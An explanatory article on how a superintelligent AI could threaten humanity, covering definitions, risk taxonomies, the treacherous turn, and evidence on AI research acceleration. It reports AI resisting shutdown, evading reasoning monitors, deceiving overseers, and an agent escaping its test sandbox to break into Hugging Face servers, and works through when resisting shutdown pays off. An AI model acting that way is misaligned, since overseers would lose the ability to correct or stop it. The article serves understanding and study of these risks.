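# How a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, and how seriously the idea has been taken

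## What "AI running amok" means and how the scenarios are sorted

The fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could run amok is that computer systems far more capable than people might kill everyone, damage civilisation beyond repair, or permanently take control of the world from humans. Several founders of computing voiced this fear, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence. In 1965, Good argued that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence behind. Some specialists now find human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Much of this disagreement is about what future machines will be like, but a good part of it arises because people use the same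 words to mean different things.

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be better than the best chemist at chemistry, the best barrister at arguing a case and the best general at planning a campaign. A chess program does not qualify, even if it beats the world champion, because it can do nothing else. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", a phrase quoted in TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala's Alignment Forum entry on the term. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires the system to outperform a large, well-coordinated group of human experts. This is a much stricter definition, since a machine that outthinks any single person might still lose to a government or an army.

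An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which stayed in the same place throughout training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Neither fault endangered anyone, but the worry is that the same kind of fault could cause harm in a system with real power.

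*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer stop or correct what AI systems do. Suppose a country lets software run its electricity, payments and hospitals until nobody remembers how to run them by hand. The off switch still works, but no minister dares to use it because those services would fail. The country has lost control even though no AI has seized power. A *takeover* is the narrower case in which AI systems act, openly or covertly, to seize power. For example, an AI that manages a company might conceal its plans from the directors until they can no longer dismiss it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both the passive and active kinds as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, much as drivers lose control of a junction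 when the traffic lights fail.

Not everyone uses "loss of control" this way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition and found none, in AI or elsewhere (in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path). They proposed three degrees: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, with extinction as the example. The strict degree makes death part of the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) instead treats extinction as one possible result of permanent loss of control, alongside a dystopia or a marginal existence. This second usage is more helpful because it separates the question of who is in control from whether people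 survive.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The term excludes a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the rest able to rebuild, and it includes permanent rule by machines even if nobody dies and people live comfortably.

### Three end states and three burdens of proof

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endings by what is permanently lost. Extinction means no humans are left alive. Irreversible collapse means people survive but have permanently lost the ability to maintain or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way of regaining it, though they may remain numerous and rich.

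Each outcome needs a different argument. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every group dies, including farmers and islanders who depend little on power grids and banks. Anyone who predicts irreversible collapse can accept that those groups survive, but must explain why their descendants never rebuild. Disempowerment requires no disaster, but anyone who predicts it must explain why people could not reverse the arrangement later, as they reverse bad laws and dismiss bad managers. Proof that an AI could black out a continent is therefore evidence of severe disruption, but only a first step towards showing collapse or extinction. Proof that officials now approve whatever their software recommends is relevant to disempowerment, but has almost no bearing on whether anyone will die.

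Sienicki and Sienicki put part of this into the arithmetic of probability. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, *E* the event that humanity reaches at least one of the three end states, and *Q* the chance of avoiding all three once *C* has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If, to use invented numbers, *C* has a 10 per cent chance of happening and humanity would come through nine such catastrophes in ten, the first term is 1 per cent. Showing that *C* is twice as likely would double that term, but it would not help settle the dispute over survival and recovery, which is about *Q*. The last term covers a slow slide into disempowerment without a catastrophe. Counting only disasters implicitly sets this term to zero.

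Permanence is the hardest part to support with evidence. Even if a society has not recovered after a century, no observation can rule out that it will recover later. Claims about the second and third end states therefore rest more on argument than claims about damage do.

### The film version and the researchers' version

In the film version of AI running amok, a machine becomes conscious, comes to hate its makers and sets out to destroy them. The computer scientist Yampolskiy called this "probably the least likely path" to a dangerous AI in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). Sienicki and Sienicki object that the story includes assumptions that aren't needed for an AI to cause harm. How an AI affects people depends on its abilities, what people allow it to do, and the safeguards around it.

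In the researchers' version, the AI is indifferent to people rather than hostile. An AI built to pursue an objective favours the actions that score best under it, and if the objective leaves out human welfare, harming people doesn't lower the score. The AI could resist being switched off for the same reason. If its objective rewards only finished work and makes no allowance for an authorised shutdown, staying on scores higher than stopping, whatever the work is. The general claim, which researchers call *instrumental convergence*, is that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed.

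The argument does not require an AI to be conscious. The *International AI Safety Report* defines even deception by its outward effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and leaves open whether the system experiences anything. The argument does not require malice either, but it could still be wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that finding an incentive in an idealised model does not prove that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed, and that a better objective might favour accepting the shutdown.

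An AI could also kill people deliberately without hating them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems that already rule the world deliberately harvest all living things, including people, as fuel and building material. Ordinary human malice remains possible too, and Yampolskiy thinks an AI that someone has made malevolent on purpose would be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

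A case from July 2026 fits the indifferent version fairly well. During a security test, an agent built on OpenAI models escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Oxford engineer Philip Torr said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that "the model wasn't malicious" and blamed a badly specified goal. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported break-ins by their own models during testing.

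As of December 2026, AI agents can do some of what these scenarios assume. They can carry out long chains of actions with little supervision, discover previously unknown security flaws, and escape from a test environment into other people's computers. An AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything, and that nobody could then shut down, is still hypothetical.

### How researchers sort the scenarios

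Chin (2025) reviewed many lists of AI catastrophes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged their categories fairly subjective. For example, one author divides the risks into decisive and accumulative, and another divides them into malicious use, races, organisational failures and rogue AIs. Three schemes are more systematic because each sorts every case by the same fixed questions.

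Critch and Tsimerman, a computer scientist and a mathematician, sort scenarios by intent. They consider only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, which may be unintentional or intended by states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In their unintentional example, machines gradually become the main producers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve. Their example of state intent is automated border defences that answer each incursion with a larger one until the war is global. The five categories cover every possible omnicide, and each case goes into the first one it fits, which prevents overlaps.

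Yampolskiy asks when an AI became dangerous and what made it so. Two stages and four causes give eight paths.

| Cause | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Sabotage by a programmer or tester | A hacker reverses the system's goal |
| By mistake | A goal that disregards human safety | A misread or foolish command |
| Environment | An AI of unknown origin, for example from a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips one bit in the hardware |
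| Independently | Unwanted traits that emerge as the AI improves itself | A superhuman AI behaves well for years, then takes over |

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used this grid as its starting point because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited. However, the grid gives the cosmic ray as much space as the badly chosen goal, so the size of a cell does not indicate how likely a scenario is.

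The third scheme, from *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), is a table that sorts scenarios by the level of the AI and the agent responsible. The levels are narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks; young AI, which is slightly above human ability and already improving itself; and mature AI, which has taken over the Earth. The agents range from careless, murderous or profit-seeking humans, through AIs with various faults in their goals, to several parties interacting, as in an arms race. The level indicates roughly how much time remains to prepare, and the agent indicates where to aim precautions. But the levels also assume a particular course of events, in which young AI passes through stages that Turchin and Denkenberger call "treacherous turn", "jailed" and "hidden", so a reader who doubts that one self-improving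 machine will pull ahead of all others will find much of the table hard to use.

### One invented case, sorted three times

Suppose a government installs an AI to keep food cheap. The engineers define "cheap" as the price of a basket of twenty goods, test the system for a year and release it. Neighbouring countries install similar systems, and the ministers, afraid of falling behind, drop the rule that an official must approve each decision. The AI steers land, ships and credit towards the twenty goods. Its reports to officials also grow more reassuring, because alarmed officials pause the system, which raises prices. Fifteen years later, a crop disease spreads widely because the same few varieties grow everywhere. Nobody knows how to run the food supply without AI, and almost everyone starves.

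Under Critch and Tsimerman's classification, this is an unintentional omnicide because nobody meant to kill anyone. The classification doesn't take into account the competition between governments or the misleading reports, and it would be the same without them. If one minister had used the system to starve a rebel province and the famine had spread from there, the case would move to "states", even though the system and its faults would be the same, because Critch and Tsimerman treat an intent to kill some people as covering all the deaths that follow.

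Yampolskiy's grid puts different parts of the case in different cells. The basket was a mistake made before release, dropping the approval rule was a mistake made after it, and the reassuring reports arguably arose independently, within the system. An engineer can see from this when somebody could have stepped in. The grid has no obvious cell for the neighbouring countries, whose example frightened the ministers.

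In Turchin and Denkenberger's table, the system counts as narrow AI because it never improves itself. The nearest entry is the early adoption of untested AI by people who accept a risk for the sake of an advantage. This classification shows the ministers' role and that the disaster required no superintelligence. It omits the badly chosen goal, because the column for wrongly aligned AI has an example only at the mature level, where a machine misunderstands happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces.

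Without the crop disease, people would eat well and the reports would still be favourable, but no one could alter the system or do without it. If that state is permanent, it is disempowerment, and so an existential catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman have no category for it because nobody has killed anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger exclude it because they count only extinction and the end of civilisation. Yampolskiy would put it in the same cells as the famine because he sorts by origin, which is the same in both cases.

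## Sudden takeover by a misaligned superintelligence

The best-known scenario has five steps. An AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself or build a better successor. Its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. While it is weak, it behaves cooperatively, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. It gathers money, computers and influence. Finally, it gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else, and after that it no longer matters whether people discover its real goals. Bostrom gave the scenario its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Later versions mostly keep the steps and change their order or speed.

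### An AI that can improve AI

Bostrom expressed the first step as a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Optimisation power grows slowly while people do the research. Once the AI does most of the research, each improvement to it increases the optimisation power available for the next. This could lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems designing better ones.

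Whether progress accelerates depends on whether research speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, that each generation doubles the speed of research, and that each further improvement takes one and a half times as much work as the last. The generations then take 12 months, 9 months, 6.75 months and so on, and the total never passes 48 months, however many generations there are. (A real system would run into physical limits long before the end of the series.) If each improvement instead takes two and a half times as much work as the last, the generations take 12, 15 and 18.75 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all the research.

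The time needed for experiments also limits the speed-up. If 3 of the 12 months per generation go on training runs that faster thinking can't shorten, then even infinitely fast researchers would need 3 months per generation, so progress could be at most four times faster. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers would run fewer useless experiments, learn more from small ones and get more work out of the same chips.

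The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares runs, argues that AI is unlikely to stall near human level. Its *The Problem* (2024) points to the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is easier than evolving a larger skull. This is good evidence that human ability is not an upper limit, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI would pass it, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and learn each result immediately, while an AI researcher often waits weeks to learn whether an idea worked.

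### The dispute over how fast this is happening

Since 2026, the debate has had measurements to draw on. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still chose the research priorities, and OpenAI expected bottlenecks to make overall progress slower than its measures of coding and experiments suggested. By October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They were much worse at some of the core engineering, failing 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of finished models), according to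 Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted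 it. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024 and still running. OpenAI's models, the blogger points out, also doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, when the company began large-scale training in step-by-step reasoning. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, and may be the same one-off gain arriving later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the leading models would now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not. Research by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, partly fits this explanation.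 Progress sped up on three of its four measures of ability at about the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, in which models get five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools.

OpenAI then published something that companies normally keep to themselves. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed it as a shared safety measure. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and notes the probability *p* that it assigns to the fourth. Over *N* such predictions:

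loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured loss on passages from its own code that the models had not seen. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news article about the post, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the models that began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. This means the average (geometric mean) probability that the models gave to the right continuation rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. These gains look modest beside the change in what the models could do. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a similar avalanche of results around 2027.

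Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The start of an intelligence explosion might look like this, but other causes would produce the same pattern. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that two years of ordinary human research took effect at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed the way it splits text into units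 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's curve and warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. The published curve shows that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models themselves improved greatly.

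OpenAI's pretraining therefore very likely did speed up, but nine months of data isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a feedback loop or the company catching up. If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten again in 2027, while a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper.

An AI doing AI research may need to improve training data as well as model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If this holds at full scale, an AI that improved only the designs would be working on the smaller source of progress, though it could improve the data too.

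In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's work at Anthropic as putting full self-improvement less than a year away, based on what he calls a naive extrapolation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

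### Goals that nobody intended

A faster researcher is a threat only if it pursues the wrong goal. The second step in the argument assumes that it will, because of how developers make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the AI's behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. The coin-collecting agent, for example, had learned to go to the coin's old position instead of to the coin.

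In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out sugar, because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that taste like sugar but supply almost no energy. Anyone who knew only the selection pressure would have had trouble predicting diet cola, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers have the same trouble predicting what a superintelligence would pursue. Bostrom argues that greater intelligence would not correct the error. His *orthogonality thesis*, from the paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant AI could understand what its makers meant and still have no reason to pursue it.

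The orthogonality thesis establishes that such an AI is possible, but not that developers are likely to build one. Language models learn from human writing and are then trained extensively to be helpful, and they usually do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this good behaviour has appeared only under conditions similar to training, and that a superintelligence would have options its training had not covered, just as chemistry gave people options that evolution had not prepared them for. Nobody can test this reply directly before such a system exists. The argument would fail at this step if researchers could reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, or if they had evidence that good behaviour survives large increases in ability and freedom.

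A small difference in goals between an AI and humanity might not matter much, since people with different goals share cities and countries without trying to subdue each other. But people are also roughly equal in power and need each other's work. In this scenario, the AI would be far more powerful than people and would not need their work.

### Instrumental convergence, with a harmless goal

A wrong goal could make an AI dangerous through instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess-playing robot as his example. He held that such tendencies would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists five intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping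 the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

Imagine that a museum has a million unlabelled beetles and an AI that earns one point for each beetle it labels correctly. The staff plan to switch it off on Friday, when it will have labelled 400,000. If it lets them, it scores 400,000. If it tries to prevent the shutdown and succeeds, it finishes the collection and scores 1,000,000. If it tries and fails, the staff switch it off at once, with 300,000 done. Let *p* be its chance of success. Resistance then has an expected score of

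300,000 + 700,000 × *p*

which is more than 400,000 whenever *p* is above one in seven.

The other incentives arise in the same way. A second computer doubles the rate of labelling, and money buys better microscopes. If the curator decides to move the AI on to butterflies, it will stop earning beetle points, so it scores higher under the current system by preventing the change. An AI that counted stars or composed limericks would have the same incentives.

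Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the argument wrongly assumes that machines would have animal instincts. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans' drives to survive and dominate came from evolution, and that even an intelligent machine would have them only if someone built them in. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a reason to preserve itself even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.

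In the beetle example, LeCun is right that a safeguard can change which action scores highest. If the museum deducts a million points for resisting an authorised shutdown, compliance scores higher at every value of *p*. However, an AI that talks the curator into cancelling the shutdown on Thursday has not resisted it, so it keeps its points. LeCun is also right that finishing the task removes the incentive to avoid shutdown, but Bostrom points out that an AI can seldom be certain it has finished. Checking the labels once more always raises the expected score a little. A target of 99 per cent certainty would prevent endless checking, but Bostrom argues that it would not rule out drastic plans, which can reach 99 per cent as well as modest ones can. A safeguard also helps only if training has made it part of the AI's goal, which is uncertain for the same reason as in the previous step.

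Experiments have supported both sides. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with their own shutdown in artificial tests in order to finish a task. Nobody had trained them to value survival, so the result fits Russell's argument better than LeCun's. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found, in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), that the behaviour stopped when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, so a clear instruction was a sufficient safeguard for the models of that year.

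### The treacherous turn

The museum's AI complies when resistance has less than a one-in-seven chance of success and resists when the chance is higher, though its goal is the same in both cases. Someone who watched it only while it was weak would see perfect obedience. Bostrom called this change in behaviour the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, does so more convincingly as it gets smarter, and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to succeed.

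He imagined people drawing the wrong lesson from years of experience. Early automated cars crash, smarter ones crash less, and the same thing happens in other industries, until everyone believes that more intelligence makes machines safer. Developers then test an advanced AI in a closed environment. It behaves impeccably because good behaviour will get it released, and they give it more freedom because of its better record.

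For this deception to work, the AI must have a goal that extends beyond its current task, know that people are judging it, and keep up the pretence everywhere, including in any reasoning its overseers can see. One objection is that an AI would attempt deception before it was good at it, so developers would catch it and be warned. But a warning helps only if people respond to it well. If developers simply train away each lie they detect, the AI may learn to lie only in ways that escape detection.

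Some of the abilities needed for such a takeover have begun to appear. Recent models are getting better at telling alignment tests from ordinary tests of ability, often because they notice that the setting looks fake. Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. A November 2026 OpenAI study, described by 虎嗅网, found that as pretraining improves, models can do more complex reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning may make them better at controlling what they do write. OpenAI had already lost some ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning.

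An AI's ability to hide a plan is not evidence that it has one. No one has publicly documented an AI that behaved well for a long period and then turned on its developers when it became strong enough. This should reassure people only slightly, because the theory predicts no such cases until an AI is strong enough to turn. The theory also implies that misaligned models should behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, which can be tested earlier. These tests are useful only as long as experimenters can deceive the models about whether they are being watched.

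### From resources to a decisive lead

Bostrom divided the takeover into four phases. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a "seed" AI that depends on them but gradually takes over more of its own development. In the *recursive self-improvement* phase, the AI becomes better than the researchers at designing AI, and its ability grows very quickly. It does not need to start out good at strategy, persuasion or hacking, because it can gain those skills by improving itself. In the *covert preparation* phase, it works out a long-term plan, conceals how capable it has become and collects resources, possibly after escaping from its developers' computers. The *overt implementation* phase begins when it no longer needs secrecy.

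The third phase has a small precedent in the agents that broke into Hugging Face and took over other people's servers, which is a kind of resource acquisition. But access to servers falls far short of control of a company, let alone a government. The agents were also trying to succeed at the test, and there is no sign that they had plans beyond it.

Whether one AI can gain a decisive lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human-level ability to superintelligence. If the second-best project is six months behind and the transition takes a week, the leader will finish before its rival starts. If the transition takes three years, both will be going through it at the same time, probably with several others close behind. Bostrom thought a fast transition would probably leave one winner, and that a slow one might not. So far no developer has stayed far ahead. According to nostalgebraist,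 OpenAI overtook its competitors in 2024 and Anthropic has since caught up.

Other AIs might be able to stop a dangerous one. Their operators could use them to watch networks, repair security flaws and expose fraud. This defence would fail if the defending AIs were misaligned in the same way. Copies of one model have the same goals, and models from different companies may have learned similar ones from similar training. Two AIs with different goals could also agree to work together and divide what they take, as states do.

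The physical world is a further obstacle, because however fast an AI thinks, ore still has to be mined and a chip factory still takes years to build. Even Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who believes superintelligence is arriving, says models now lack practical know-how, working pipelines and experiments. The usual answer is that an AI need not build its own industrial base if it can hire, persuade or deceive the people who run the existing one. That is plausible for small purchases but harder to believe for anything the size of a national robot industry, unless governments also want the industry, as they do in the most detailed takeover story.

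### Three accounts compared

The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of an AI that programs better than any person. By September a successor called Agent-4 has sped up research on algorithms to 50 times the pace humans could manage alone. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it with a Chinese rival only months behind. In one ending the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, both governments build robot factories on the advice of their AIs, the American and Chinese systems strike a bargain with each other, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other ending the company shuts Agent-4 down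 and builds a more transparent system, and humanity survives with a very small group of people in charge.

Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a story about an AI, called Sable. During a 16-hour run on hard mathematical problems, Sable plans to escape its developer's control, reasoning in a form the developer cannot read. It later gets out, copies itself, and acquires money and human helpers. Unlike Bostrom's AI, it delays making itself much smarter because it cannot yet be sure that a smarter version would share its goals. This complicates the first step, because if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a misaligned AI has its own reason to fear an intelligence explosion.

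| | Bostrom (2014) | *AI 2027* (2025) | Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Probably explosive: minutes to days, or months to a few years | Under a year from superhuman programmer to superintelligence, then more than two years to the killing | A plan within hours, then a longer covert campaign before the great leap in intelligence |
| Secrecy | The AI hides its abilities and aims until it is ready to strike | Staff catch the AI, and a committee decides what to do | The AI stays hidden until people can no longer stop it |
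| Number of AIs | Most likely one, far ahead of the rest | Two leading systems in many copies, which strike a deal | One, in many copies, which prevents rivals from appearing |

The differences affect what people could do about the danger. In Bostrom's fast version, nearly all the useful work has to happen before the AI reaches human level, since there may be only days afterwards. In *AI 2027*, people are warned in time and the outcome depends on a vote, so whistleblowers, inspectors and treaties could all change it. Its dates are also specific enough to check. Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate of a doubled pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timetable, but the two are only loosely comparable because the story's multipliers describe research on algorithms, while METR measured how quickly finished models improve on well-defined tasks.

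Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the details of their own story. They compare it to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator can predict who will win but not the moves. But chess players start with equal forces, while a new AI would start with few resources and run on hardware that people own and can turn off. The comparison becomes fair only once the AI has spread beyond its developer's control and gathered its own resources, so the prediction depends on those earlier steps succeeding. One of the problems Sable works on during its run in the story is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026, and this did not lead to a takeover.

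## Could a takeover cause extinction, and how likely is it?

An AI that had taken control of the world would not necessarily kill everyone in it. It might find people useful, or harmless, or not worth the trouble of hunting down. Extinction is hard to bring about even on purpose, because people live on every continent and adapt when conditions change. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. A few thousand could eventually revive the species, according to Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, who wrote about the problem in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

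Humanity's survival so far is only moderately reassuring. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, notes that some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped people out if they had happened today. Unlike an asteroid, an AI might also pursue any survivors if it had a reason to.

### Six barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to an existential catastrophe into a series of barriers, each of which could stop it. For a misaligned AI, the sequence might run as follows:

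1. **Alignment** fails when the system does not respect the goals or limits its designers intended.
2. **Evaluation** fails when tests miss the danger, or when managers see the results and release the system anyway.
3. **Containment** fails when the system gains a way to affect the world. It need not escape, because operators may give it broad access for convenience, or people may simply act on what it tells them.
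4. **Governance** fails when companies and regulators recognise a hazard but do not restrain it, perhaps because each company expects its rivals to go ahead.
5. **Intervention** fails when people notice too late, or shut down one part of a system while the other parts keep running.
6. **Preservation and recovery** fail when too little survives, whether people, knowledge or organisation, for humanity to regain its footing.

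The list makes it easier to see which barriers a piece of evidence is relevant to. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an agent could get past the third barrier, but it provided almost no evidence about the sixth. The order is also only one possibility. For example, a terrorist's AI could be perfectly aligned with the terrorist, and then the first barrier would offer no protection.

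The number of barriers matters less than whether they could fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is about 1.6 per cent. If all six rest on the same mistaken belief, for example that a system is trustworthy because it has behaved well for years, they could fail together, and the chance could be as high as 50 per cent. The treacherous turn would produce this kind of shared mistake.

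Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by the chance of recovery alone. With the same starting figures, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance of not recovering, the overall risk is 1 per cent. Now a new safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes. The chance of catastrophe falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of not recovering from one rises to one in five. The overall risk drops to 0.8 per cent, even though recovery has become less likely.

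### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. The researchers left aside whether an AI would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by constructing one.

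They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, and reached a different verdict on each.

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch every warhead in the world, some people would most likely live through the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Pathogens.** Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The report is more guarded. In the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them separately.
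- **Climate manipulation.** If an AI merely sped up ordinary global warming, people would move to the places that were still habitable. Deliberate heating of the planet on a sufficient scale was a true extinction threat, and the team accepted that it might refute their hypothesis. But they could not say what AI would contribute to such a scheme, which would also have to escape international monitoring.

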